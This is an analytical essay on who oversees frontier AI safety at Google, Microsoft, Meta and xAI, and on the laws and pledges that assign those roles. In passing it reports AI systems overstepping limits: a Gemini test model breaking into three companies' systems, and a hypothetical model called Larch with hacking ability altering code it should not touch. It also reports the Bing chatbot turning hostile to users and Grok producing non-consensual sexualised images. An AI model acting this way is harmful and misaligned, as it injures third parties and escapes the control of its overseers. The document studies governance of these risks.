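Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His comment appeared in a collection of vendors' reactions, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but the staffing ratio supports it, with almost 900 Anthropic employees for each METR evaluator. The six will have to choose a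 few areas to study closely. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR can only publish and hope that the directors, the trustees or the public respond.

Anthropic has not promised to slow down alone. According to thezvi, it commits to embedded evaluators in its share-offering document but treats pacing as something the whole industry must do together. In the same document, Anthropic describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. An executive who proposes a long pause has to explain how Anthropic would keep paying for computers it was using less.

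Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei nonetheless made a broader promise on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the delay in training the company's next model, which is good evidence that he meant it, at least for a delay of weeks. But the promise is his own and is not in the written policy. A director or responsible scaling officer who wanted a longer pause than Amodei did could quote his promise to him but could not cite a rule requiring him to stop.

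## Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: safety review inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly AI companies, so their directors mostly oversee AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, also runs a search engine, YouTube and a cloud computing business. Microsoft sells Windows and Office, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. At these companies, a finding about a model has to go through more managers before it reaches a director, and directors have to divide their attention among more subjects.

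A large company can more easily afford to delay a model. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's shareholder votes, reports that Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025. Holding back one model would not threaten its survival. But Google puts its models into many of its products, so a delay can disrupt several departments at once.

### Google's councils and its launch forum

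Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google, builds the Gemini models. Four bodies with rather similar names review its work or advise on it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two of them, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the others:

- The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility.
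- The AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from future systems with broadly human-level abilities or more. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads it.
- The Launch Review forum approves model releases.
- The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations to the board and management about long-term opportunities and risks.

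Only the Launch Review forum has explicit power to approve releases, but Google does not name the forum's chair or members when it describes this power. Their jobs matter because a forum led by Ibrahim or King would have different incentives from one led by the executive who has promised Gemini to the rest of Google by a certain date.

The AGI Futures Council lets some directors discuss AI risk with managers outside board meetings. However, it also covers subjects such as scientific projects and international standards, so a director could attend every meeting without learning that a particular model had failed a test.

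### The unnamed decision-maker

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme but still significant risks. The company sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches a critical level.

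A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument. The February 2025 version similarly required approval from a "corporate governance body" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Version 3.1 added a governance section, but it does not name any of the councils or the forum. It states that Google has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has escalation procedures. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

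The framework and the progress report together suggest that the Launch Review forum is the "governance function" for most releases. But an employee who disagrees with a launch would need to know for certain whether it is, and who can overrule it. Google may well explain both internally.

Whoever decides has considerable discretion. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google's response may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company make an alert less sensitive because the alert is inconvenient.

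For misuse risks, reviewers may also consider whether other companies' public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic also allows this marginal risk argument, but Google's framework does not require Alphabet's board to approve a decision that relies heavily on it.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. According to Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Fortune (2025), Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and made similar pledges in 2024. A Google spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model.

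Google released a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety risks some weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported on 17 April, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

Despite the delay, Google may have tested the model thoroughly. But outsiders could not check until Google published the report, when people had already been using the model for weeks.

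Google's senior managers, or whichever internal body approved the launch, could have held the release until the report was ready. The framework then in force gave them little support for doing so, because it required an approved safety case only for models that reached a critical level, and only before "general availability". An experimental release could therefore reach the public before that requirement applied. Alphabet's directors could also have ordered a delay, although managers would expect to resolve a problem like a missing document without them.

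Google did better with Gemini 3, released later in 2025. At launch, it published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy. It had given the UK AI Security Institute early access, and independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, assessed the model. The earlier failure therefore seems to have been fairly easy to correct once Google made the report part of the launch.

### A test that reached three companies

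In September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the computer systems of three companies during a test in May. The release process could not have prevented this because nobody was seeking to release the model then.

The test took place about a month after version 3.1 took effect. Google treats dangerous hacking ability as a misuse risk, and it requires the framework's deployment safeguards against misuse only when it makes a model available outside the company. It also requires protection for the model's weights, but this is meant to stop people from stealing or altering the model and does little to stop the model from attacking others.

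The framework has stricter rules for models that might undermine human control. If such a model reaches the relevant capability level, the governance function must approve high-risk internal deployments as well as releases. A hacking test with access to real networks could reasonably count as a high-risk internal deployment. But testers may not think of their work as a deployment, so they might not ask for approval.

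The staff who ran the test and controlled its network access were in the best position to stop it. Google's managers could have required a separate team to check that the test environment was closed. Alphabet's directors could have demanded the same check in advance, but they could not have intervened during the test unless somebody told them about it.

About four months passed between the test and the confirmation. Alphabet's board meets every quarter, so the directors could have heard about the intrusions at a regular meeting and ordered changes to later tests before the public knew. If they did not hear about the intrusions, the company's reporting failed in a way that a better launch review would not fix.

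### Who covers AI on Alphabet's board

In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee. The committee helps the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI risks "as needed", according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The full board remains responsible for AI strategy and risk.

Roger Ferguson, chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners, chairs the new committee. Its other members are Marty Chávez, a partner at an investment firm, and Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. The same three directors make up the Audit Committee, which Ferguson also chairs. The new committee therefore brought no new people to the subject, although Alphabet presents it as a source of specialised attention. It met once in the remainder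 of 2025, while the Audit Committee met thirteen times that year.

The full board has more technical knowledge. Its chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are also members. Directors can also hire outside advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking management. They could have an independent specialist examine a safety case, which would give them some information that Google's managers had not selected.

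SHARE, a Canadian shareholder association acting for a church pension plan, led a proposal to add oversight of AI and its effects on human rights to the charter of Alphabet's Audit Committee. Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the committee's formal duties when it reorganised its committees in October 2025. SHARE (2026) argued that a clear mandate would help with "timely escalation when risks arise", and pointed to recent settlements over Google Assistant and chatbots.

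Alphabet's board recommended a vote against the proposal. It argued that assigning AI to one committee was unnecessary because all ten directors already oversee it, and that broad committee duties let directors respond as risks change. This is a fair argument for a company that uses AI almost everywhere, but when a whole board is responsible for a subject, no single director has to follow it between meetings, and a worried employee has no obvious person to approach.

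Shareholders voted on 5 June 2026. The proposal got 3.73%, and three other proposals about AI also failed.

| Proposal at Alphabet | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B shares | Board's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on water used in AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% | Existing environmental reports cover it |
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% | The full board already oversees AI |
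| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% | Existing policies and testing reduce the risk |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% | Existing privacy and AI rules cover it |

Page and Brin could decide the result by themselves. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, and together they hold 52.7% of the voting power. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the figures in the third column by assuming that all Class B holders voted with the board and removing their votes. All four AI proposals would still have failed, so the founders' control only partly explains their defeat. It made a much bigger difference to a proposal for one vote per share, which received 31.10% but would have got an estimated 95.9% without the Class B votes.

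The AI oversight proposal seems unlikely to have prompted Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee before the vote, although the same analysis suggests it did. The proposal included a complaint about the October reorganisation that created the committee. It more plausibly led the board to explain its oversight of AI. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that supported the proposal, noted that Alphabet's reply clarified this oversight for the first time since the reorganisation.

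### Microsoft's executives and their delegates

Microsoft names its senior AI official more clearly than Google does. Natasha Crampton, its Chief Responsible AI Officer, signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). She leads the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and advises product teams. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has covered responsible AI.

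The office is known for its reviews of "sensitive uses". Product teams must report a project if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A system that helps decide who gets a loan could qualify, even if its model is quite weak. These reviews can catch harms that a test for dangerous abilities would miss, because the harm depends on how a customer uses the model.

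Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also covers the most powerful models. Microsoft first screens a model using general tests of abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. It does this during and after the first phase of training, again after later training, and before deployment. A strong result leads to a closer assessment, which rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before it deploys the model.

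Staff then send the evidence and a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" in charge of AI governance, "or their delegates", who make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. This duty is useful because a low score from a half-hearted test could otherwise pass as evidence of safety.

Crampton reviews changes to Microsoft's practices under the framework, but the framework does not give her a veto over releases. She may be one of the executives who decide on a release, or a delegate. Delegation is practical in a company that deploys many models, but the framework sets no minimum seniority for delegates. A manager several levels below the chief executive could therefore approve a model without the board knowing it exists.

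Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause both development and deployment until it can. This is firmer than Anthropic's current policy. But Microsoft's own executives decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the promise applies only if they conclude that the safeguards fall short.

Microsoft also lacks standards for two of the five dangers it tracks. Its framework defines four levels each for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomy. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, the company is still studying how to test models and what level of risk to accept. A safety team that found signs of either would have to persuade an executive without being able to cite a threshold.

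### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using an OpenAI model. Within days, users found that in long conversations it could become hostile or declare its love for them. On 17 February Microsoft limited people to five questions per conversation and fifty per day.

Microsoft could have introduced a simple safeguard at launch by limiting conversation length. Its top executives had the authority to require the limit or delay the launch, and the Office of Responsible AI could have pressed for either. The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI was not a dependable check, since Microsoft had already bypassed it for the test in India.

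Microsoft deserves credit for noticing the problem quickly and restricting a heavily publicised product, though it did so only after the public had done some of the testing. A chatbot's strange remarks are also easier to correct after release than a stolen model or a successful cyberattack.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* now describes a central process that checks before release that teams have dealt with the risks. That process might catch a similar problem today. The frontier framework might not, because it mainly concerns models that Microsoft builds itself. It covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A product that relied on a lightly adapted OpenAI model would depend on Microsoft's broader reviews and on whatever safety work OpenAI had done.

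### Meta and its controlling shareholder

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, left the release decision to a leadership team. Research and product staff assessed the remaining risk, and other specialists could review their work. The leaders could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. If a model reached the framework's critical risk level, Meta was supposed to stop developing it.

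SaferAI's ratings showed that this framework included no role for an executive risk officer or internal auditors. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, leads the group that builds Meta's models, so he is responsible for both their progress and their safety. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee, but its directors must also handle privacy, child safety and advertising on some of the world's largest social networks.

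Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he controls about 60% of its shareholder votes. The directors can legally order a delay or dismiss him, but he can use his votes to replace them. A director who opposes him on safety can therefore delay a decision or resign publicly, but would struggle to win a long dispute. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is in a weaker position because he would need the support of Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

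In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He also suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. The delay shows that such concerns can change a launch date at Meta, but it is unclear from his account who raised them or whether anyone had to persuade him.

Zuckerberg could certainly have ordered the delay himself, and Wang probably could have too. Concentrated control makes such decisions fast, since a chief executive convinced of a danger does not need to win over shareholders. The risk is that a safety team has nobody else to appeal to if he is not convinced. A case in which Zuckerberg wanted to launch and somebody else stopped him would be much better evidence of independent oversight.

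### xAI and Grok's images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and builds it into the social network X. When SpaceX bought xAI, the company gained a parent whose directors also answer for rockets and satellites. Musk runs SpaceX too, so the purchase did not put an independent chief executive above him.

xAI's framework, which also scored poorly for oversight in SaferAI's ratings, concentrates on weapons, hacking and loss of control. In early 2026 Grok caused serious harm of another kind.

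From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, without their consent, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok often posted the results publicly. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Some days later, X announced that it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

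The first restriction reduced the number of people who could make such images, but paying users still could. Musk or the managers in charge of Grok could have switched the feature off as soon as the pattern became clear and restored it with better filters. Before launch, a technical team could have found the problem by asking Grok to undress a person in a photograph. It is unclear whether a team ran this test and was overruled, or never ran it.

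Outside pressure may have had more effect than internal review. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. SpaceX's board could not have helped at the time because SpaceX did not yet own xAI. The board could now require xAI to get an independent review before it launches a feature like this, but it would be imposing that rule on a business run by SpaceX's own chief executive.

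### The four companies compared

The table combines the companies' own rules with what is known about who controls them. The entries for Meta's and xAI's release decisions are less certain than the others.

| Company | Board body | Named executive | Technical team | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Alphabet's full board, with help from the Risk and Compliance Committee | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chair the safety council; Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind's safety and security teams | Launch Review forum |
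| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Natasha Crampton, Chief Responsible AI Officer | Model testers, with company-wide rules from the Office of Responsible AI | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Meta | Full board and its audit and risk oversight committee | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A leadership team, under the 2025 framework; Zuckerberg in practice |
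| xAI | SpaceX's board | No executive risk officer in the framework SaferAI rated | xAI's own engineers | Probably Musk or managers he chooses |

Of the four companies, only Microsoft has no founder or pair of founders who can outvote the other shareholders. Its directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive over a safety dispute without expecting a controlling shareholder to reverse the decision. But Microsoft's framework lets a delegate settle such a dispute long before the directors learn of it.

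## Laws and agreements that assign oversight roles

A company writes its own frontier safety framework, so it can leave decisions to an unnamed delegate or limit its directors' involvement. Outside rules now restrict that freedom. Delaware courts expect directors to oversee a company's main risks. The European Union and three American states have rules for AI developers, and six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. Such rules can give someone the power to stop a model, or only require the company to record who already has that power.

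### The duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe the company. This includes a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting to them whether the company is obeying the law. He also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

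Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they never try to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports. Both require bad faith, so a director who was only careless or slow has not breached the duty.

For years almost every such claim failed. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The company argued that it had followed government food rules and that managers had told the board about its operations in general. The court replied that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that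 sold only food, and that directors have to make their own effort to monitor a risk so central to the business.

The 2021 Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to technology. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had to accept the shareholders' account at that stage. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly, that management had no duty to report on it at fixed intervals, and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

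Zurn allowed the claim to go ahead on both the grounds that the directors had not set up a system for monitoring safety and that they had then ignored the warning of the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. An AI company whose board hears about safety only when the chief executive chooses to raise it would be in a similar position to Boeing.

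In January 2023 a ruling on McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run the company. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge, Travis Laster, held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and report them upwards.

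The duty to report upwards may matter more to an AI risk executive than the rest of the ruling. In the Larch example, the executive read a two-page memo asking for a delay, but the board got one vague sentence. The executive could breach the duty by deliberately hiding the memo, but not by misjudging what to pass on. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, is also its chief science officer, so he probably counts as an officer, but a head of preparedness several levels below the chief executive might not.

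### Why these claims are hard to win

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so they usually have to show first that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. They then have to show that the directors acted in bad faith. The Boeing and Blue Bell cases both settled, so neither produced a final judgment that the directors had broken their duty. A few weeks after the McDonald's ruling, Laster dismissed the claims against that company's directors because they had responded to the warnings, even if their response had not worked.

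Since 2025, Delaware law has also limited the records that shareholders can normally inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so the wording of those documents matters more. For example, describing a test result as "elevated" might protect directors who could say they didn't know how serious it was, but it might also help shareholders show that the directors never asked.

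Another obstacle is that courts have mostly applied the duty to lawbreaking. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about risky mortgages, because deciding how much business risk to take is the directors' job. An AI company's directors could argue that releasing a powerful but lawful model is also a business risk. That argument gets weaker as governments pass AI safety laws, since ignoring a breach of those laws looks more like the Blue Bell case than the Citigroup one.

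Directors could already question managers and order a delay, and the duty gives them a personal reason to do so. But a board can satisfy much of it with a committee, a regular agenda item and careful minutes. People harmed by a model cannot use it, because any money recovered goes to the company. The duty also does not cover every developer. Microsoft is a Washington corporation and SpaceX, xAI's parent, is a Texas one, and courts in those states need not follow Delaware courts.

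### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act does not specify who inside the company should do this. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, assigns these responsibilities in its chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

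Its eighth commitment divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. A company that fills these roles as the table describes can normally assume it has allocated responsibility properly.

| Role | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
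| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the measures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is the three lines model with the board above it. The rule for the third role, support and monitoring, is the most demanding because the executive who challenges the risk owners must be separate from the executives who build the models. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese oversees both research and safety, so she could be a risk owner but would not fit the third role. The head of preparedness might fit it, if the post is senior enough. OpenAI could also defend a different arrangement, since the Code allows for differences in size and structure.

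The Code also requires that people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no amounts, so a company could still give a team less than the team wants, but a European regulator could now ask whether the team has enough to do its job. When OpenAI's Superalignment team said it had not received its promised computing power, it could complain only to its own managers or the public.

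Signatories also promise a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include incentives that don't reward staff for taking excessive risks, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns. Companies should remind workers of their whistleblower protection policy every year. A survey is a fairly weak tool, but it might reveal that engineers have stopped objecting, which a count of formal complaints would miss.

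OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can try to show that it manages systemic risk without this division of roles.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

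Under the Code, a company should go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This includes internal use, which most launch reviews neglect. The Code does not specify which of the four roles makes the judgment, so the chief risk officer may monitor a decision without being able to block it. Having four roles makes it more likely that someone will object, but the company decides whether an objection affects the outcome.

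### Japan's advice on a chief AI officer

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026) is the least binding of these documents, but it gives an executive the clearest power of approval. A Japanese government body published it in March 2026 as guidance for private companies in general, not as a law for frontier developers. It recommends a chief AI officer who belongs to the top management team and reports directly to the chief executive, with an AI governance office to do the daily work.

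The officer also sits on a steering committee with the heads of technology, data, information security and legal affairs, among others. This committee helps decide whether to adopt high-risk uses of AI, how much risk to tolerate and how to respond to major incidents. A system that could significantly affect people's lives, liberty, property or safety should require approval from both the officer and the committee. The company should also assess the system's effects and fairness, and keep a human responsible for final decisions.

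A company that followed this advice would give its risk executive a near-veto over such systems. But it would also make the same person promote AI, since the officer is responsible for AI strategy and for balancing returns on investment against risk. The European Code separates those jobs. The reporting line is also a concern, because Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse in the financial crisis.

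The manual suits its main audience better than it would suit OpenAI or Google. A manufacturer that buys AI tools from several suppliers may mostly need one person who knows which departments use them, and the Japan AI Safety Institute describes companies where nobody knows this. The manual also lists excessive centralisation among the main risks of its approach. Its sample first-year plan schedules audits and exercises for about the ninth month, so the officer would approve systems for some time before anyone checked how well the arrangement worked.

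### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices and how they review safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

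The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promise legally binding. If a framework requires a safety committee to approve each release and an executive releases a model without that approval, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework can also lead to penalties.

The company still writes the framework. California does not require a board committee, a risk executive or a veto, so a framework that leaves everything to "management" could comply. The law may even discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main duties. Executives probably worry more about a public finding that their company broke its own safety rules.

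Developers may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate.

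Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

This creates a way to reach the board that executives cannot legally block. The tester who found Larch's hacking ability could use it after the safety team's memo stalled. But a quarterly report would come too late for a launch in two weeks, and directors would still have to act on it. An ordinary engineer who noticed Larch changing code it should not touch might not qualify for SB 53's protection and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

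Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow, and an agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone might fall outside it. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

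New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act adds no special protection for staff, who depend on the state's existing whistleblower law. It creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks, so the office's officials may be used to examining companies' reporting lines and checking what companies tell them.

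Neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 does require safety audits, which distinguishes Illinois from other states with AI safety laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An audit can show whether a committee met, saw the test results and approved the release as the framework required. This makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but if the framework lets one executive accept any risk, an auditor can only confirm that the executive did so.

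An audit's reliability also depends on the auditor. Crowell & Moring notes that California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. A federal law like this could set these requirements for developers in every state.

### The White House Accord

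On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page whose formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
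- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on his company's behalf. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft has, however, accepted the European Code, which Meta has not.

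Meta's choice is less surprising given Zuckerberg's role in drafting the text. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), relaying reporting by Semafor, says that he proposed a set of principles to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then circulated a draft among other executives. The companies were largely choosing their own obligations, and several had already partly met the ones they chose. For example, Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already halt a release.

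The Accord's wording is stronger on giving directors information than on giving them authority. A director on the committee would hear from the internal team and the outside auditor as well as the chief executive, and OpenAI's directors badly needed such additional sources in 2023. But the Accord doesn't mention release decisions in any of its four layers. A determined committee could read its duty to get problems fixed as a power to hold a model back until management had fixed them, while a timid one could accept a promise to fix them after launch. The Accord also calls the auditor and the committee independent, but not the internal team, so a company could put that team under the executive who builds the models.

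Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. It says that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law. Some lawyers think they could be enforced sooner. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise, because US law forbids deceptive business practices. The promise would have to be specific enough to break, and the commission would have to be willing to sue. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the administration's AI task force, which works with the companies to carry out the Accord.

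The Accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The Cato Institute considers it an advantage that companies can choose their own auditors, since government licensing could be slow and rigid. But an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a second-hand account of a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both negotiated for restrictions on what outside evaluators could publish. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. That is a legitimate aim, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a cut protects a secret or hides an embarrassing result.

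The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These standards could eventually make audits comparable, but competitors who agree on how to develop their products risk breaking antitrust law. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Company lawyers may therefore prefer standards on paperwork and testing to any agreement about when to stop development.

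### What the signatories have done since

OpenAI took the most visible step in November, when it signed agreements with its four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds it plausible that these agreements satisfy the Accord, but notes that OpenAI cited the Accord and not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-level access. A modest agreement can lower expectations, because a company that meets it can claim to have kept its word. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than the Accord requires, but it grew out of a pledge Amodei made more than two weeks before the signing.

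The other commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

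The companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before the standards are due. The auditor could help shape the standards, or have little to audit against for the first few weeks. The promise about the board is also the least firm, although a committee meeting is the easiest step to arrange. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which suggests that the committee will come from SpaceX's board.

Even so, the meetings could have legal consequences that the Accord itself lacks. Directors of a Delaware company who receive an auditor's warning can no longer claim that nobody told them. If they knowingly ignore it and the model later causes serious harm, shareholders could argue that the directors behaved as Boeing's board allegedly did after the first 737 MAX crash.
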